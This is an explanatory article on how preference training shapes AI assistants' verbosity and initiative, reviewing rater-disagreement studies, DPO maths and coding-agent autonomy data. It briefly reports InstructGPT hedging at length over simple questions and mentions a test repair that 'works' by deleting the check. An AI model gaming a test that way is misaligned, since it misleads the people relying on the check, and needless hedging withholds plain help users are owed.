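# Training one assistant for users who disagree about how much help they want

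## How ratings teach an assistant how much to say and do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text and increasingly take actions on a computer in response to requests. Developers build them in two main stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of helping. Then raters, who may be people or other models standing in for people, judge which of its answers are better, and the developers train it to produce more of what the raters preferred. This second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes how long an assistant's answers are and how far it goes beyond what a user asked for. Raters disagree among themselves about both, as do users, but most assistants come out of training behaving the same way with everyone.

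Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a failing software test, a small piece of code that checks whether other code works. The assistant could change the faulty line without comment, or change it and add three paragraphs explaining what went wrong. It could first ask whether the test or the code being tested is at fault. Or it could fix the line, rename two confusing variables and write a second, missing test. All four responses are defensible. A programmer an hour from a release may want only the fix, while a student may want the explanation. Someone who already distrusts the test would welcome the question, and the owner of a neglected project might be glad of the extra work.

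Verbosity is how much an answer says relative to what the request needs. Proactivity is how much an assistant does unasked, such as asking questions, offering suggestions or acting without approval. The bare fix is low on both. The explained fix is more verbose but changes the code in the same way. The question is short but proactive, and it delays the repair. The unrequested improvements are also proactive, but may come with very little commentary. "More help" therefore has several dimensions, and we can't tell from a rater's liking for long explanations whether that rater wants variables renamed.

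### From ratings to behaviour

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, using a procedure whose outline is still in use, though details have changed. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The result was a starting policy, the term for an assistant seen as a rule that gives the probability of each response to each request. Contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 requests. Each ranking yields a set of pairs, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. A second network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to score any answer with a single number. Finally, the policy generated answers to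 about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the policy toward higher-scoring answers.

Raters' habits shape how the assistant behaves. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length over simple questions. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed the weight of the ball, its density and several other factors before it mentioned the pumpkin breaking. They suspected the cause was their own instructions, which had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knows.

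Getting from choices to scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten chose the explained fix over the bare one, the best-fitting lead for the explained fix is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

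The next step is to raise the policy's scores, with a limit, since the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones raters saw. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, present it, subtracts a penalty for drift:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression x is the request, y the response, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting policy. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and equals zero when they are identical. The objective has an exact solution:

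π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Because the score only multiplies the starting probability, responses that ask the user a question can score well and still remain rare if the starting policy almost never produced them.

β is the price of moving away from the starting policy. When it is high the policy stays close to where it began, and when it is low the scores take over. Take the bare fix and the explained fix as the only candidates, equally likely at the start, with the lead of 0.85 that came from a seven-to-three split. With β = 1 the trained policy explains its fix 70% of the time. With β = 0.5 the share is 84%. With β = 0.1 it is 99.98%, and the bare fix, which three raters in ten preferred, turns up about once in 4,800 requests. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment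 From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn of this amplification in general terms: hard optimisation can turn a small gap between scores into a large shift in behaviour. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so "high" and "low" change places.)

The 70% mixture does not serve the minority well either. If users split as the raters did, a policy that explains at random 70% of the time gives users the version they prefer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always explaining would suit 70% of users. Doing better than that requires some information about the user or the situation.

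Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the objective's solution so that a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, plus a term that cancels within each pair. Training then adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

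### Where the rater drops out

Each training record in this procedure contains the request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the identity of the person who chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning information that affected the choice but never reaches the reward model. Training on everyone's pooled ratings without this information fits the model to an average rater who, as *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) points out, matches no actual person.

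The seven-to-three split could come from ten raters who each choose the explained fix seven times in ten, or from seven who always want the explanation and three who never do. A single policy could suit the first group but not the second, yet both produce the same proportions and the same lead of 0.85, so the formula cannot distinguish them. The problem lies in the data as well as the formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews a result that pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the mix of preferences among differing raters, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. InstructGPT's contractors did produce such rankings, but the training formula split them into pairs.

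Majority aggregation removes further information about how raters disagree. When several raters judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the label that most of them gave, which *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard practice. A seven-to-three split and a unanimous verdict then enter training as the same label. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeller, to save money, so there were few votes to aggregate, but the data also seldom show where a second contractor would have chosen differently.

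With more than two candidate answers, pooled training also acts as a voting rule, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats another candidate. Suppose 40% of raters like the bare fix best, then the explained fix, then the fix with improvements. Another 35% rank them in reverse, and the remaining 25% put the explained fix first and the bare fix second. The explained fix wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for the bare fix and 35% for the fix with improvements, so it gets the top score even though only 25% of raters like it best. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for answers that no group strongly objects to, and report the classic complaint that it favours bland answers.

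Training can account for who gave each rating by adding one term to the policy. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without this term on preferences from 1,500 people. Their pooled model is an ordinary DPO policy, π(y | x). Their personal model is π(y | x, u), where u identifies the user and selects a short learned code that the software places before the request. Part of the personal model's training uses a generic user, which gives it a default for people who weren't in the training data.

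### Error, occasion and lasting difference

How much the missing rater matters depends on why raters disagree. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) address this question with methods that survey researchers use for unreliable answers. They separate three causes: the difficulty of the item, stable differences between people, and passing states such as fatigue or distraction. These causes also need to be kept separate in ratings of assistants.

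An error is a judgment that the rater would withdraw on seeing what went wrong. A rater might prefer one repair of the failing test without noticing that it "works" by deleting the check. Zhang and colleagues list mistakes in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, as a cause of disagreement separate from verbosity and from requests with several reasonable readings. A rater can also make the same error repeatedly. In an example from Chew and colleagues, two people judge a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and the one without medical knowledge gets it wrong both times. The dataset they analyse has a better check for errors than asking the same rater again. Two months after labelling, annotators reviewed labels and the reasons for them without knowing whose they were, and a label counted as an error if its own author now rejected it.

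An occasion effect is a change in how one person judges the same answers at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small direct test in which ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) also found that repeated judgments were less stable on harder scenarios. Sometimes a rater may have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored an identical exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

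Such wavering can make people disagree often even when they have the same preferences. Suppose each person prefers one option in every pair and chooses it four times in five. Two judgments by the same person then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, the figure in the three-day test. Two different people with identical preferences would agree equally often. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differ too much to compare the two rates directly, but raters with identical preferences could disagree about that often, so a raw disagreement rate is weak evidence that people want different things.

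A lasting difference is one that recurs on other days and that the person stands by on reflection. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three clear-cut groups of 20 raters, who favour answers of 20 to 35 words, answers of 60 to 90 words, and a technical style. Each group is 80 to 85% consistent. Real people are harder to sort. Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier, and 92% still endorsed them. Yet the same participants' scores and rankings, given minutes apart, matched on the favourite model only 68.8% of the time. Endorsing one's own general statement is easy, so the 92% is better evidence of stable ideals than of stable choices between two particular answers.

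Repeating the question can also miss differences in how raters interpret it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean actionable. Each will answer consistently, and the first may favour the explained fix every time. Clearer instructions might remove this difference, even though it looks like a lasting difference in taste.

These causes call for different treatment. Averaging over many raters removes errors and occasion effects if they scatter evenly, but they don't always. In a set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the other half. Fitting an assistant to an individual helps only if the difference lasts, because a model fitted to a user's temporary impatience will be wrong once it passes.

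Researchers and developers have responded to disagreement in four ways. The first is to train on everyone's ratings together and give all users the resulting default. The second is personalisation, which makes the assistant's behaviour depend on information about each user. The third is to use a distributional reward model, which preserves the disagreement in training by predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The fourth is to judge help by its effects, such as whether the programmer's test stays fixed or whether the student can repair the next one alone.

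## What raters disagree about in length and detail

How well each of these responses works depends partly on whether raters have lasting tastes. Researchers have looked for such tastes in data where several raters judge the same pair of answers, which shows how often people disagree and about what. They have also looked at many judgments by the same rater, which can show whether that person's choices follow a pattern.

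### How often raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual raters' labels for two collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously published only combined labels. Most of the requests came from real users' conversations with chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters for each pair. The raters chose the better answer or declared a tie, and marked each preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each. Its raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a wider gap as significant.

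A pair counted as diverging if its raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Such shares depend partly on how many people rate each pair. If, as before, raters all prefer the same answer but pick it only four times in five, three of them will be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³) and four of them 41% of the time (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). Adding a fourth rater raises the share of split pairs from 48% to 59%, even though nobody's preference has changed. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences should remove much of this inconsistency, but some will remain, since even strong preferences did not always recur in the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward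 Modeling*.

Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, the quadratically weighted Cohen's κ:

κ = 1 − (mean squared gap between two raters' labels for the same pair) / (mean squared gap that chance would produce)

The labels run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The agreement score, κ, weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between two raters' labels, so two opposed strong preferences count far more than a slight preference against a tie. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average squared gap between raters was 73% and 61%, respectively, of what random labels would have produced.

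Reported agreement is much higher in other collections, partly because their creators filter the ratings before measuring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs. Three to five raters placed each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three ratings closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. If five raters split three to two in favor of the second answer, giving −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, this procedure discards the two who preferred the first, averages the rest to 1.67 and records a 2, which is a clear preference for the second.

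Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment for the high figure. They filter out large disagreements because these suggest that a task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. This is sensible for judging whether a piece of code works, but for judging how long an explanation should be, the filter removes the disagreement that a developer would need to see.

### What the disagreements are about

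To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each collection to check whether they agreed on the causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table leaves out the refusal categories, which mattered mainly in MultiPref.

| Cause | What the two answers differed in | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
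|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, explanation or examples | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | Which reasonable reading of the request they addressed | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | Technical depth and the knowledge they assumed | 10% | 10% |

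Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. One user in MultiPref asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer gave a numbered list of factors in 356 words. The second said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Someone who had never bought jewellery might want the list, while someone standing in a shop might want the short answer. But the answers also differ in format, so a rater who chose the short one could have been objecting to the numbered list rather than the length, and the label doesn't record the reason.

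Disagreements about complexity or about what an underspecified request means can look like disagreements about verbosity, but they need different remedies. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat can be equally long and still assume different amounts of physics. A user in HelpSteer2 asked the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters who split over these answers disagree about what the user was asking for. Asking the user to clarify might resolve this, but a setting for shorter answers would not.

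Earlier research established that raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that individual raters often disagree about verbosity. These findings are compatible. If 60% of raters prefer the longer answer in every pair, the group clearly favors longer answers, but raters still disagree about every pair.

The broad ranking, with verbosity first, is more reliable than any single number in the table. The percentages come from small samples. For a share of 38%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 pairs and about 13 with 50, so the difference between 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 could easily be chance. The coders also had to work out why other people had disagreed, and their agreement on the full set of causes for a pair was moderate (κ = 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2).

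Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not errors, and they criticise reward models that favour one answer as firmly on pairs where raters disagree as on pairs where they agree. Their coding supports the claim that the answers differed in ways people can reasonably value differently. But it can't establish that the rater who chose the 53-word answer would choose short answers again, because it doesn't track individual raters from one pair to the next.

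### Whether the same person keeps wanting the same length

PRISM, a public dataset, contains repeated ratings from identifiable individuals. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and collected the data in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about a controversial topic. In each one, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and at the end the participant wrote comments on it.

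PRISM is useful for studying taste because every rating carries a code for the person who gave it, and participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. But participants wrote their own requests, so PRISM can't be used to measure how often two people disagree about the same pair. The sample also leans toward White, Western and educated people, and all of them spoke English.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used these ratings to work out which features of an answer people reward. They analysed 29,347 answers to opening messages, which 1,396 participants had rated in 7,978 conversations. Their comparisons stay within a conversation, where one person has scored several answers to one request:

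rating = conversation baseline + sum of (weight × feature) + model effect + position effect + error

The baseline accounts for whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, such as a generous rater or an easy request. The model effect accounts for some models being better than others, and the position effect for where an answer appeared on the screen. The remaining variation shows whether answers with more of a feature scored higher than other answers to the same request.

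Chen and colleagues measured twelve features from the text, including length (the logarithm of the word count), relevance to the request, lists and headings, and refusal language. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features held equal. The corresponding figures were 3.69 points for relevance, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for refusal language. The best and worst answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart, so length accounts for only a modest part of what people reward.

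The association also doesn't prove that people like length for its own sake, because longer answers can contain more, and participants tended to describe them as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. In later turns, where both candidate answers came from the same model, the association shrank but persisted, at 1.84 points. People rewarded length more when their own message was long, and more in conversations about controversial topics than in open-ended ones.

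Chen and colleagues also looked for these preferences in the written comments, using text-matching rules to find requests for a change in length. The rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. The real shares are probably higher, because an independent coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, missing indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of the comments the rules flagged were false alarms.

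Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. The opening survey, which asked how much broad qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety mattered, was much less informative. The qualities a participant valued most did not predict how strongly that person rewarded length. A developer who wants to know what length a user prefers would do better to ask directly.

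### Real differences, unreliable estimates

Chen and colleagues then let the length weight, meaning how strongly a rater's scores rise with the length of an answer, vary from person to person:

length weight = average + lasting personal deviation + deviation for this conversation

Each participant's ratings were divided by that participant's usual spread so that people who use the whole slider wouldn't look more opinionated than people who stay near the middle. On this scale, the average length weight was 0.23, and the standard deviation was 0.17 both between people and between one person's conversations.

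If the personal weights on length follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% fall below zero, so they usually reward shorter answers. Each person's weight also varies from one conversation to the next, which accounts for half of the total variation. With both sources included, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the weight falls below zero in about 17% of conversations. Most participants thus agreed that longer answers were better but differed over how much better.

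The evidence that the personal differences are real is good but depends on the statistical model. Chen and colleagues found that allowing for lasting differences in how much weight people give to length improved the model's fit by 103 on the likelihood ratio, a standard measure. In 100 simulated datasets in which people had no lasting differences, the improvement never exceeded 5.7. Allowing for the kinds of request each person tended to make barely changed the estimate. However, the results of a second method, which makes fewer assumptions but is much less precise, were consistent with no lasting differences.

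Estimating one person's length weight is much harder. The usual check is to split each participant's conversations randomly in half, estimate the weights separately in each half, and see whether the same people have high weights in both. The correlation between halves averaged 0.02 across the twelve features, and the correlation for length was no higher.

The reason is the small amount of data per person. Participants had a median of six conversations, so each half contains about three, each with at most four rated answers. The ratings are also noisy. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for large inconsistencies and found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same request differed by 15 to 90 points. When ratings can vary that much, an average length effect of 5.56 points is hard to detect in a dozen ratings, and one person's departure from that average is even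 harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this explanation by simulating participants who did differ by the estimated amounts. Even then, the estimates from the two halves of each participant's data correlated at only 0.044 for length, which means that the error in each estimate is nearly five times as wide as the true spread between people. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, each half would need about 22 times as much data, or roughly 60 conversations per person, for real differences to make up 50% of the variation in the estimates. This assumes that each new conversation is as informative as the first few.

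It's therefore unsurprising that personal information did little to predict ratings. A pooled model, which applied the same weights to everyone, correctly ranked two answers from a new conversation 65.8% of the time. Adding participants' written comments on their other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from personal information. A record of which models a person had liked did equally well, though with less certainty. Using weights estimated separately for each participant lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding demographic details lowered it by 0.55. Replacing the simple pooled model with a more flexible one that also used no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

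These results come from predicting old ratings from a handful of conversations. Kirk and colleagues ran a different test when they brought back 530 of the participants to talk to assistants trained on their preferences. Still, the results show that a lasting difference between people can be of little use to a system that has to infer it from a few ratings.

### What fifty-word answers leave out

All the PRISM figures come from very short answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. The models did not always keep to 50 words, and the median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample has 57. About 13% of the answers break off mid-sentence because the model reached its output limit. Answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* average about 1,700 characters, or roughly 280 words at six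 characters a word. The 53-word necklace answer would have been an ordinary length in PRISM, but the 356-word one would have been far longer than usual.

This restriction could hide much of the disagreement about length. One person's ideal answer might be 100 words long and another's 300. Both would choose a 70-word answer over a 45-word one, and so appear to prefer longer answers. But they would disagree about the two necklace answers, because 53 words is closer to the first person's ideal and 356 is closer to the second's. PRISM could record these two people as having the same taste, so the spread of 0.17 is a poor guide to how far people differ over answers of several hundred words.

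The cap also affects how to interpret the finding that more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. People who receive 50 words on a controversial topic may well want more. Their requests don't show that users of an assistant that already writes at length want even longer answers.

### Answers that no rater saw

The cap is one case of a wider limit on preference data, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for differences in values instead of length. They surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as a plea for productivity tips. The researchers had selected three of the answers to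 express different values, for example traditional or secular values, or an emphasis on security or self-expression.

Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. A developer who collects ratings on such answers will learn little about the other 59%, however carefully the raters choose.

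The usual way to produce candidate answers makes this worse. Developers generate each answer independently, so every candidate is a fresh draw from the same narrow range. If a style has probability p of appearing in one answer, the chance of seeing it at least once among four is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

Averaged over the models, a set of four independent answers included a traditional one for only 15% of requests. If the chance is the same for every request, a single answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. At that rate, a rater would need about 22 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

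Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to be included. They did this by asking one model to write four answers together that represent diverse values, without specifying which values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%.

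They then tested whether the wider choice of answers changes what a model can learn. They prepared three sets of answers to PRISM's opening messages: four independent answers from one model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from one model. Another model, GPT-4o, replaced the human raters and picked the answer that best expressed a target value. It applied the same preference throughout, so only the candidate answers differed.

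The researchers used DPO to train a small version of Meta's Llama model toward traditional values, then compared it with the original. GPT-4o judged the trained model more traditional in 49% of comparisons after training on independent answers from one model, where 50% would mean no change. The figure was 56% with the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models answering independently, and 81% with negatively correlated answers from one model asked for variety. Training toward secular values, which the models already favoured, produced smaller gains. Giving the small model examples in its prompt, without further training, failed to move it toward security-minded answers even with the wider choice of answers.

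The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 shared requests, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. The median rater took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers a better chance of telling lasting tastes from passing ones.

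Community Alignment was not built to study verbosity, and its default answers came from a model instructed to keep them short. To build a similar dataset for length, researchers would show raters answers of perhaps 50, 150 and 350 words to the same request, and test the same raters again on different days. This might not repeat the success with values, since Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the benefit for learning only on two broad dimensions of values. Their result does bear on the 39% and 24% that Zhang and colleagues first reported. Those shares depend on the answers the raters saw as well as on the raters themselves, and a more varied set of answers would probably have divided the same people more often.

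The limit also applies to proactivity. One PRISM participant commented on a conversation that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". If none of the candidate answers includes a question, the ratings can't show that the participant wanted one, and a dataset without written comments would contain no record of that wish.

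## How users differ over the initiative an assistant takes

An assistant can contribute more than questions without being asked. It can respond to the failing test in at least four ways, each of which leaves the user with different work.

| Choice | What the assistant does about the failing test | What is left for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks whether the test or the code is at fault | Answering, then waiting for the repair |
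| Suggest | Points to the faulty line and proposes a fix | Making the change or ignoring the advice |
| Act with approval | Prepares the change and waits | Reading it, then accepting or rejecting it |
| Act alone | Changes the line, reruns the test and reports | Checking afterwards, or not at all |

Researchers divide an assistant's initiative into levels in different ways. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, use three levels: preparing material without showing it, suggesting, and executing without further confirmation. Their middle level covers both advice and finished changes that await approval. An older scheme has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried those roles in a pilot survey of developers, who found them slow and difficult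 to interpret, so the final survey used a plain five-point scale.

Each choice can apply to work the user requested or to extra work. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well assistants remember users' preferences, has separate settings for which actions need approval, contacting the user unprompted, and adding tasks the user didn't name. A programmer might let the assistant make a requested fix without approval but object if it also renames variables.

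The four choices also do not form a scale from less help to more. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people tried an assistant that could help directly, ask first or stay silent. One participant preferred direct help because answering a question each time would become "tedious and annoying" and unwanted help was easy to ignore. Another wanted the assistant to ask first, to leave room for independent exploration, and a third chose silence. Asking first would have suited only one of these three people, even though it looks like the compromise.

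### What users allow a coding agent to do

The largest body of evidence comes from usage logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user had changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

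Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one message from the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as one change in how people supervise, from approving every step, which makes interruptions rarely necessary, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Users may interrupt for reasons other than wanting less initiative. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users have less reason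 to interrupt when Claude has just consulted them, so the logs partly reflect how Anthropic trained the agent.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined how much work each prompt sets off, using about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. In typical novice sessions, one prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

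Most of this gap has other explanations. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions and 63% more words. Without these controls, experts got 2.4 times as many actions and 5.3 times as many words as novices. The expertise rating may account for some of the remaining gap, since the model based it partly on how precisely people framed their instructions, and a precise instruction can keep an agent working for longer. The word count also doesn't measure how much Claude explains, because it combines commentary for the user with the other text Claude writes as it works.

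Usage also depends on defaults and habit. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay and have had time to find the settings. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which an automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. A rise in unsupervised work after that date would therefore be weak evidence of what users want.

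Approvals are weak evidence of preference too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which makes the case for the change, reports that users accepted 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests, only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users were more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed. This fits the expertise study, where people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

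### What people say they want

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 203 developers reported how much autonomy they gave coding agents in various activities. Their answers varied much more between developers than between activities. This seems to support fitting an assistant to the person, although part of the variation may come from how people use a five-point scale, since each developer answered all the questions in one sitting.

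Outside programming, how much people want an assistant to do depends heavily on the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents, with each person judging one use from each of nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health or professional work. The two surveys are compatible, because writing code and testing it have much more in common than booking a flight and responding to emotional distress. A person's setting for one kind of task may therefore carry over to similar tasks but not to other areas of life.

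Many of the respondents wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say, which Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy. Wheeler and colleagues also describe an earlier audit by Shao and colleagues, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers in that audit most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant an agent more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing or a way to undo its actions. Someone who refuses to let an agent act alone today might agree if the action were easy to reverse.

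### When the help arrives

Whether users welcome unrequested help can depend on when it arrives. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial code editor, which 15 professional developers used for five days of ordinary work. The editor made 229 suggestions. Developers opened 52% of those that followed a commit, which saves a finished piece of work, and 46% of those that followed a request to the AI that looked ambiguous. Just after declining an edit by the AI, they opened 31% of suggestions and actively dismissed 62%.

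Timing may not explain all of this difference, because a developer who has declined an edit has already turned the AI down once. One participant said the follow-up felt "like advertisement". Only 39 offers followed declined edits, and all 229 offers came from 18 machines, so a few people's habits could noticeably change the percentages.

The same developers wanted different things, and their preferences did not always fit on a single scale from less initiative to more. One preferred to call up help with a keyboard shortcut but also wanted a review to start automatically after every commit. Another, an architect with more than ten years' experience, wanted the software to open the chat without asking and to leave out the explanations, yet found its offers too frequent. A third, with three to five years' experience, asked for detailed comments.

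A laboratory experiment gives a cleaner comparison of assistants that wait and assistants that step in. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), 18 programmers worked with three versions of an assistant. The basic version responded only to prompts and comments in the code. A proactive version also started conversations and edited code, but gave little sign of where it was working. The full version, Codellaborator, was just as proactive but had a visible cursor and could hold conversations beside the relevant code.

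On a seven-point scale of disruption, participants rated the basic version 1.6, the proactive version without a cursor 4.6 and Codellaborator 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance. Proactivity shortened the time people needed to make sense of each response from about 35 seconds to just under 20, but the total time they spent on the tasks didn't differ measurably between the three versions.

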